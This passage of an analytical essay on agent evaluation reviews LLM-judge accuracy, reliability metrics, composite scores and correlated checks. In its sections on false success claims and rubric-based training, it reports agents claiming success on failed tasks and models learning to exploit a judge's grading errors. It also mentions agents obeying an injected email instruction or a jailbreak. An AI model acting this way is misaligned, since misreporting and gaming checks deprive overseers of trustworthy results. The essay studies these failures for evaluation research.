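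The winning rubric has five criteria. The agent must verify the customer's identity, check the order, carry out the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors and communicate clearly. The researchers removed one criterion at a time, and more failures passed only when they removed the one about carrying out the request.

One simpler baseline added four labelled example runs to the generic rubric, which raised the false-pass rate to 32.7%. Another marked every run as a fail. Its false-pass rate was zero and it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the learned rubric, but it could never identify a good run. Reports should therefore give the false-pass rate alongside the share of good runs that pass, which was only 20% here with either rubric.

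The evidence that learning the rubric helped is weak. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, all in favour of the learned one. If the rubrics were equally good, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time by chance. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the learned rubric and 23 with the generic one. The method may work better with a stronger judge, but Quinn and colleagues tested only one judge.

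One argument is that a false pass matters more than a false rejection, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use, while a false rejection only requires a retry. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent's work. But a judge that rejects 80% of good work is of little use for comparing two agents.

### False claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they claimed success in the closing message. Advani identified the claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and manual labels agreed with the search in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

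He then tested whether five models acting as judges could tell these false claims from real successes, using the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a judge gives two false claims failure scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two real successes 0.4 and 0.2. It orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

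No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, up from 0.576 with it. By the same measure, Quinn and colleagues' judge performed at chance with both rubrics.

Advani also compared false claims of success with failures that the agent admitted. Since all of these runs failed, a judge based only on outcomes would score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they consistently rated the runs with false claims as more successful. This is the most direct evidence that the agent's wording influenced the verdict.

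Advani reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld. This result adds less than it seems to, because the test also compared false claims of success with admitted failures. The agent failed the task in both cases, so a perfect judge of task completion would have scored about 0.5 too.

A classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it was not trained on. Reviewing the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of those runs would be false alarms. Unlike the judges, the classifier was also trained on labelled runs. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

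Judges can also fail in the opposite direction. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a smaller model as a judge on τ-bench, and the model marked 97% of runs as failures, including all 64 successes. The paper's explanation is that success depends on the final database, which the transcript doesn't show. Giving judges the full task specification did not help, so Advani concludes that they fail to use the information they have. Under either explanation, an evaluator with access to the database should check it directly.

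### Optimising for a judge's approval

If nobody optimises against a judge, its errors may be scattered across many kinds of answer. Training an agent on the judge's scores concentrates those errors, because it reinforces whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met and had three stronger models check the same answers. The share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science.

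Training produced more errors of largely the same kinds. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. With a stronger judge, the three models rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and that share did not grow.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores served as a better estimate of true quality, graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by 22 points from its peak. The over-optimisation curves for reward models show the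 same pattern.

Sonnet's grades can also be wrong. A constant bias could explain a gap between the two judges' scores, but not why one score fell while the other rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could explain that divergence, so the experiment is strong evidence of over-optimisation but not proof.

Wang and colleagues had a firmer standard, a program that checks the phone's actual state. They trained copies of one agent with different sources of reward and then graded them all with this program:

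| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The first agent had an advantage, because the same program supplied its reward and its final grade. The last two judges were equally accurate, but Qwen marked more failed runs as successes, which may be why its agent did worse. The gap between the two agents disappeared at the end of training on the full set of tasks, so it may be chance.

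Better judges don't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge and still found that models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

Choosing answers by a judge's scores puts similar pressure on the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the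 same prompt. Among answers to one prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

### Where judges do well

On the phone tasks, the best judge matched the final human labels 90.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The judge also ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.97.

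These results are much better than Advani's, probably for two reasons. A screenshot often shows the outcome itself, whereas a customer-service conversation mostly shows what the agent said about it. Advani's main test also used only failures that agents had presented as successes, which are the hardest to spot, while the phone runs included obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues' figures imply that their most accurate judge passed about 15% of failed runs. That rate ranged from about 6% to 40% across the 30 combinations of model and method they tested. The combination with the lowest rate also rejected more than a third of the successful runs.

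Judges can also find problems that tests miss, such as the policy violations behind corrupt success. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly selected assessments from their judge by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them.

### Calibrating a judge

An evaluator should first check whether the model judge can see the evidence that decides the question. If a script can check the outcome, the judge should assess only what the script can't. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark Agents' Last Exam uses model judges for under 7% of its workflows. In the paper's own system, models only label evidence, and fixed rules determine the verdict.

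The next step is to estimate a, the share of correct work that passes, and b from a sample of known outcomes, as the invoicing team did with its test suite. The difference a − b, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For Quinn and colleagues' judge with the generic rubric, J is 0.20 − 0.173 = 0.027, so the earlier correction would turn an error of one percentage point in the score into one of 37 points.

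The known outcomes used to measure the judge must be separate from those used to improve its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that reached 80% agreement with people on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The sample used to measure the judge also adds uncertainty, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both this sample and the test itself.

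Each agent needs its own sample for estimating the judge's error rates, because those rates can differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the shared rates suited neither. Using separate rates in the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

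A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human grades. It is near 1 for an excellent judge and near 0 for a useless one. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points.

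Suppose the invoicing team wants to know how often agent A explains its patches clearly. Engineers read 50 explanations, chosen at random from A's 200, and accept 25 (50%). The judge passes 30 of the same 50 (60%) and 132 of all 200 (66%). If λ is 0.5,

estimate = 50% + 0.5 × (66% − 60%) = 53%

The judge's own pass rate would have been 13 points higher.

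## Why one number cannot summarise correctness and trust

Even if the invoicing team removed every grading error and knew exactly how good its two agents were, it would still have to choose between them, and they may be good at different things. In a new example, separate from the earlier figures, the team measures three qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. Correctness is the share of patches that fix the bug, security is the share of simulated attacks that the agent resists, and repeatability is the share of tasks on which the agent gets the same result every time.

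| Agent | Correctness | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A *composite score* is one number computed from several measurements, usually a weighted average. With equal weights, the agents tie:

A: (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70

B: (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70

If correctness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A wins:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.75

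If security counts for half instead, A loses:

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.625

B scores 0.70 whatever the weights, because its three results are equal. A wins when security's weight is below 25%, and B wins when it is above 40%. In between, the winner depends on how the rest of the weight is divided.

Even with equal weights, the scale of each measurement affects how much it counts. Suppose the team switches to harder attacks and both agents resist half as many as before. Security falls to 0.2 for A and 0.35 for B. With equal weights, A now scores higher than B, 0.63 to 0.58, although neither agent has changed.

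### Three objections to a single score

The simplest objection to a single score is that it loses information, since very different agents can both score 0.70. Every summary loses information, so this matters only when the missing detail would change a decision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No company would treat them as interchangeable. But a developer who only wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's may lose little by using an average of several measures, provided that those measures tend to rise and fall together.

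A more serious objection is that an average lets a strength compensate for a fault. With equal weights, an agent with perfect correctness and repeatability would tie with B even if it resisted only one attack in ten. Some trade-offs are reasonable, such as accepting a slow agent because it is cheap. But if an agent leaks customers' bank details, its correct patches don't repair the damage. The objection therefore applies to qualities that have a minimum acceptable level, and someone has to decide which qualities those are.

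Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average for this reason. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They report safety separately, as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the worst kind. An agent that commits the worst kind on 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations on 4%. Lower severity can offset higher frequency even in the separate safety score, so a buyer needs to see both figures as well.

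The third objection is that trust depends on what the agent is used for. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency is essential in an automated software pipeline but a defect in a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas each time. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it works unsupervised. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a similar problem for chatbots. A user who tries only the top three models on a leaderboard may like none of them if all three suit people whose tastes differ from the user's.

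This objection rules out a universal trust score, but not a score for one known use. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this position. It measures agents on five properties and first checks whether one agent is at least as good as another on all five. It calculates a weighted total only when the priorities of a particular deployment are known.

### What reliability includes

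"Repeatability" in the example is a simplification. In a paper first posted in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources |
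| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

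The measure for outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two agents from earlier that both average 80%, the steady one scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

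The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the other set has 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed at random.

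Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. Newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

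The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Resistance to rewording is one of three measures within robustness, so it counts for a ninth of the total. If a model improved from 0.6 to 0.9 on this measure, its overall score would rise by only 0.033. A small gain in the total could therefore hide a large gain in something a buyer cares about. The paper's main finding doesn't rest on the total alone, since many of the separate measures also improved little. The paper recommends looking at the measures that matter for a given application.

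### Ninety per cent once, 43% eight times

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass^8, the chance that it solves a task on all eight attempts. If the average is 90% and attempts are independent, pass^8 can range from about 43%, when the agent has a 90% chance on every task, to 90%, when it always solves the same 90% of tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real attempts are often not independent, in which case multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer.

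An evaluator who has run a task n times and seen c successes can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, this gives 9 / 45 = 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. That shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky set lowers it.

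Even recent models can solve many more tasks at least once than they can solve every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%). If Astra's chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. It must instead have solved nearly half of the tasks almost every time.

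*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should account for differences between tasks when interpreting any of these measures. The choice between Kimi-K3 and Astra and the choice of weights both depend on the use.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

An evaluator can avoid the problem of scales by using only rankings. Each task ranks the models, and a rule combines the rankings, much as an election combines ballots. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply a famous result about elections, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

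- No single task always decides the order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model cannot reverse it.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

The example has nine tasks and three models, X, Y and Z. Four tasks rank the models X, Y, Z from best to worst. Three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Majority voting produces a cycle, because X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

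Many leaderboards instead use the *win rate*, which is how often a model beats another model on a task. By this measure, X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. If we add a model W that loses to Y on all nine tasks but beats X on three, Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, even though each task still ranks X, Y and Z in the same order.

Zhang and Hardt searched for such effects in eleven real benchmarks that combine rankings. In more than half of them, they could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the list of leaders just by adding weaker models. These are worst cases, because they searched for the most disruptive additions. They also found that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the less stable its overall ranking tends to be.

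Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses the size of each difference. Adding a third agent can't change the order of A and B. But the ranking does depend on the scale of each score, as it did with the harder attacks. In seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt showed that adding random labels to some tasks could change the overall ranking considerably, even though random labels shrink the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order on it.

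Arrow's theorem also allows for a consistent ranking of a particular set of agents. Its last condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real measurements often agree. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on 22 older language models and 57 school and university subjects. Majority voting always produced a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

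When majority voting produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, one suggested approach is to check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 other datasets, this procedure gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for 21 and a shortlist for 18. It eliminated no models on the remaining dataset.

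With only two agents, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply and majority voting always gives a consistent answer. The vote picks A over B because A is better on two of the three qualities. It would still pick A if A resisted no attacks, so a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee a good choice.

The choice of ranking rule also affects how easily a developer can game a leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the win rate and 13 under the average score. The win rate is therefore harder to game by training on the test, although adding an irrelevant model can upset its ranking more easily.

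### The case for a single score

The best argument for a single score is that choosing requires ranking the options. If the invoicing team picks A, it has decided that A's advantages outweigh its poor security, whether or not it wrote down any weights. If it does write them down, colleagues can at least object to them.

Long profiles are also hard to compare. One agent clearly beats another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. If the qualities were unrelated and there were no ties, this would happen in a quarter of comparisons with three qualities, but only one in 512 with ten. Real qualities are usually related, which makes clear wins more common, but a buyer with ten figures per agent will still usually face a trade-off.

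This argument supports a ranking for one buyer with one purpose. It gives no reason to think that the same ranking suits everybody, or that a ranking should be based on an average.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such simplified measures. Nguyen (2024) uses the term *value capture* for cases where a simple metric replaces richer values, and objects that the metric distorts them. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong but thinks distortion alone doesn't explain it. People use proxies because their full values are too complicated to measure, and a distorted measure may still lead to good decisions. He therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

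Neth considers proxies that leave out something that matters. Suppose that what matters is x + y, that limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and that neither quantity can be negative. Maximising a proxy that counts only x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of 3 each, which totals 6, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 each, which totals 4. Neth's condition for harm, *Actual Balance*, holds when some omitted quality is currently above its minimum and every reachable situation with that quality at its minimum would be worse than the current one.

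A composite score can have two faults that are easy to confuse. Its weights may not suit a buyer, who can then recalculate the score from the separate results. It may also omit a quality that nobody measured, and publishing all the separate results doesn't fix that. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used together can still miss something important. Nguyen's objection applies even when a score leaves nothing out, because a company that adopts a published trust score also adopts its publisher's priorities.

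### AgentAudit's cap

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the convenience of a single score while preventing the worst cases of high scores on some aspects offsetting low scores on others. The framework, developed under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, scores ten aspects of an agent's run from 0 to 100. The paper argues that ten scores are difficult to compare across many agents, so it combines them into a weighted average. Following the user's instruction and getting correct results from tools count for 15% each, and security counts for 8%.

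On its own, this average would give 92 to a run that scores 0 for security and 100 for everything else. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to the tools' results or integrity of execution scores 29.9 or less. The cap works for this run, but it makes the total jump at the threshold. If the other nine scores are 100, raising security from 29.9 to 30 lifts the total from 30 to 94.4.

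Averaging over tasks then undoes much of the cap's effect. Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks each. GPT-5 hit the cap of 30 on two tasks, one with a malicious instruction hidden in an email and one with a *jailbreak*, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. On the other seven tasks it averaged 95.0, nearly the same as Claude Sonnet 5's 95.6. Its average over all nine was 80.6. A company whose agent reads email from strangers needs to know about the two failures, but the average doesn't reveal them, because fairly good scores on every task could also produce 80.6.

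A run can also go badly wrong without reaching the cap. AgentAudit labels each run as well as scoring it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task, but its label was "Unsafe_Compliance", which means the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. If the label is right, the score is badly misleading.

The label may be wrong, however. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 both received it on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and each model attempted each task only once. The results are therefore weak evidence about which model is more trustworthy. Better measurements would not remove the problems with the cap and the averaging, because those follow from the formula.

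The labels also show differences that the average scores don't. Sarvam 105B averaged 57.6 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 45.7, which suggests that Sarvam is somewhat safer to use. But AgentAudit labelled four of Sarvam's runs as unsafe compliance and only two of Llama's. Llama more often avoided harm by failing to understand the task. A developer would need to fix the two models differently, and a buyer might reasonably prefer either or neither.

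### Matching the rule to the decision

The rules give different verdicts on the invoicing team's two agents:

| Rule | A | B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Ranking acceptable agents for one known use |
| Average, capped at 0.30 if security is below 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Sorting many agents to find those that need a closer look |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | Judging a system that is only as good as its weakest part |
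| Gate: security of at least 0.60 | Fail | Pass | Allowing or refusing a particular use |
| Full profile | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Informing buyers with different needs, or finding what to repair |

With the minimum, a high score can't make up for a low one, but the result depends only on the worst score. An agent with 0.4 on all three qualities would tie with A, although A is much better at fixing bugs. A 0.4 for security also counts as equally bad as a 0.4 for repeatability, which makes sense only if the scales are comparable.

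A gate applies only to qualities that have a real minimum, and each quality can have its own threshold. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into regular use. Gates can also reject every candidate, which an average never does. Rejecting them all may be the right decision, or it may be a reason to give the agent fewer permissions.

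Somebody has to choose a gate's threshold, and a small change to it can reverse a verdict. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by how often they scored at least 0.75 on all three attempts at a task. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking largely intact, but raising it to 0.90 lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.74, which corresponds to reversing the order of roughly one pair of agents in eight. The team should therefore base the threshold on the harm it is willing to risk, and fix it before seeing the results so that it can't pick one that lets its favourite agent through.

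Gates and averages also work well together. The invoicing team handles customers' payment details and reviews patches only lightly, so it could require a security score of at least 0.60 and then choose the agent that fixes the most bugs. Only B qualifies today. If A's developer raised its security score to 0.60 without lowering its other scores, A would pass the gate and the team would choose it because it fixes more bugs.

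## What several checks prove, and what shared blind spots take away

Gates and averages both rely on measurements that can be wrong. In the invoicing team's trial, the company's test suite passed 30 of agent B's broken patches along with 90 good ones. The team could add further checks, such as a second test suite, a model judge or an engineer who reads the code. How many broken patches these would catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones.

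### Three checks at 70%

Suppose every patch that passes the test suite goes through several more checks, and the team rejects it if any of them flags a problem. Check k catches a false pass with probability s_k, so it misses one with probability 1 − s_k. *Independent checks* are checks whose mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases. If a miss by some of the checks makes a miss by the others no more or less likely, the probabilities multiply:

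chance that all n checks miss = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

For three checks that each catch 70% of false passes, this gives

0.3³ = 2.7%

One such check would leave about 9 of B's 30 false passes in place. Three would leave fewer than one on average.

Now suppose that 20% of the false passes are invisible to every check. For instance, the bug report may have left out a requirement, so nobody who wrote a test or read the patch knew to look for it. Each check still catches 70% of all false passes, which means that it catches 87.5% of the visible ones and misses 12.5%. The chance that all three miss is then

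0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

With a shared blind spot, the second check lowers the miss rate only from 30% to 21.3%, and the third to 20.2%. About 6 of B's 30 false passes would survive all three checks, instead of fewer than one, although each check looks exactly as good as before when the team tests it alone. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring the miss rate below 20%.

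Checks can also miss some of the same cases without sharing a complete blind spot. Suppose each check misses 5% of the easy half of false passes and 55% of the hard half, which is again 30% overall. Even if the checks are independent within each half, 8.3% of false passes get past all three, about three times the 2.7% that comes from multiplying the overall miss rates. Multiplying gives too low a figure whenever the same cases are harder for every check.

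Assuming independence can also be too pessimistic. If two checks each miss 30% of failures and are independent, both will miss 9%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 30%. It is 0% if each check catches everything the other misses.

### The cost in good work

Every added check also has a chance of rejecting good work. If four checks each wrongly reject 5% of good patches, and those errors are independent, together they reject

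1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

That would be about 17 of B's 90 good patches. The loss is smaller when the checks' errors overlap. If all four wrongly rejected the same patches, the team would lose only 5% of its good ones.

The team can reduce the loss by requiring more than one flag before it rejects a patch, but more false passes then escape. For four independent checks that each catch 70% of false passes and wrongly flag 5% of good patches, the choice looks like this:

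| The team rejects a patch if | False passes that escape | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any check flags it | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| At least two checks flag it | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| At least three checks flag it | 34.8% | 0.05% |

The first rule is less wasteful if a flag only sends the patch to an engineer for review. Engineers would then read 17 good patches unnecessarily, but the team would keep them.

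### Su's "Goodhart bound"

The product rule also underlies a theorem about agents that exaggerate their success. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes a system that gives long-lived agents more resources and permissions when their work holds up under verification. Su defines the *gaming rate* as the share of an agent's claimed successes that are false. Under the theorem, which Su calls a Goodhart bound, this rate cannot exceed the product of the checks' miss rates. Su assumes that the checks are independent, that a false claim doesn't benefit the agent if a check catches it, and that an undetected one benefits the agent as much as a real success.

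The proof establishes something narrower. The product is the chance that a given false claim escapes, while the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how often the agent fails. If p is the true success rate, m is the chance that all checks miss, and the agent claims success every time,

false share of accepted claims = (1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

An agent might succeed on 20 of 100 tasks but claim success on all of them. If the checks miss 40% of false claims, they let through 32 of the 80. The team then accepts those 32 and the 20 true claims, so 61.5% of accepted claims are false, although the bound would allow at most 40%. The example fits Su's assumptions if getting caught only cancels the payment, because the agent then loses nothing by making false claims.

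When the agent succeeds at least half the time, the false share can't exceed m, so Su's inequality holds. The inequality can break down for agents that usually fail, which are the ones a buyer most needs to catch. Better checks do help with such agents. Lowering the miss rate to 2.7% would reduce the false share of the same agent's accepted claims to 9.7%. Whatever the success rate, the product limits the share of all tasks that end in an accepted false claim, which is 32% in the example.

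Su's evidence on gaming comes from a simulation in which the agent's tendency to make false claims is programmed in. The full system reduced the gaming rate from 33.3% to 11.5%. Reviewing one metric instead of several raised the rate only to 11.7%, so even the simulation gives little evidence that more metrics reduce gaming. Su also ran two real models on 60 tasks under four conditions. Between 0% and 1.7% of runs ended in a false claim, and Su acknowledges that such short, externally checked tasks cannot test the theorem.

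### Nine judges, about two votes

Evaluators often combine model judges from different companies, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how well this works with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

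For each judge, Kohli recorded which answers were wrong and then calculated how strongly the errors of every two judges were correlated. The average correlation, r, was 0.391. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of checks*, which is how many truly independent checks would carry the same information:

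effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the nine judges, this is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Five judges were worth 1.96 independent ones. If further judges were equally correlated with the rest, any number of them would be worth at most 1/r, or about 2.6, independent judges.

To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same error patterns at each level of difficulty but voted independently. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 points less and barely better than its best judge (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the real panel fell short of the simulated one by 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best judge beat the real panel on both. But an evaluator needs enough labelled cases to identify the best judge before relying on it alone.

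All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An evaluator who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore greatly underestimate the error rate.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and also a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. No weighting can recover the right answer on an item that all nine judges got wrong. When most judges share a mistake, a method that learns from their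 agreement may even treat the mistake as the truth.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.047 higher than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem worse, lowering the effective number to 1.94.

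The choice of sentences could explain part of this. Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about, so some of the judges' "errors" on them may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

### From labels to agent runs

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar figure at Amazon with a larger panel. They combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges, which decided whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth about

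21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 votes

The panel matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge beat it, unlike in Kohli's study. But the comparison favours the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's label as the reference, mostly without human review, when the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the products. A single judge that was right where the panel was wrong would usually have been marked wrong.

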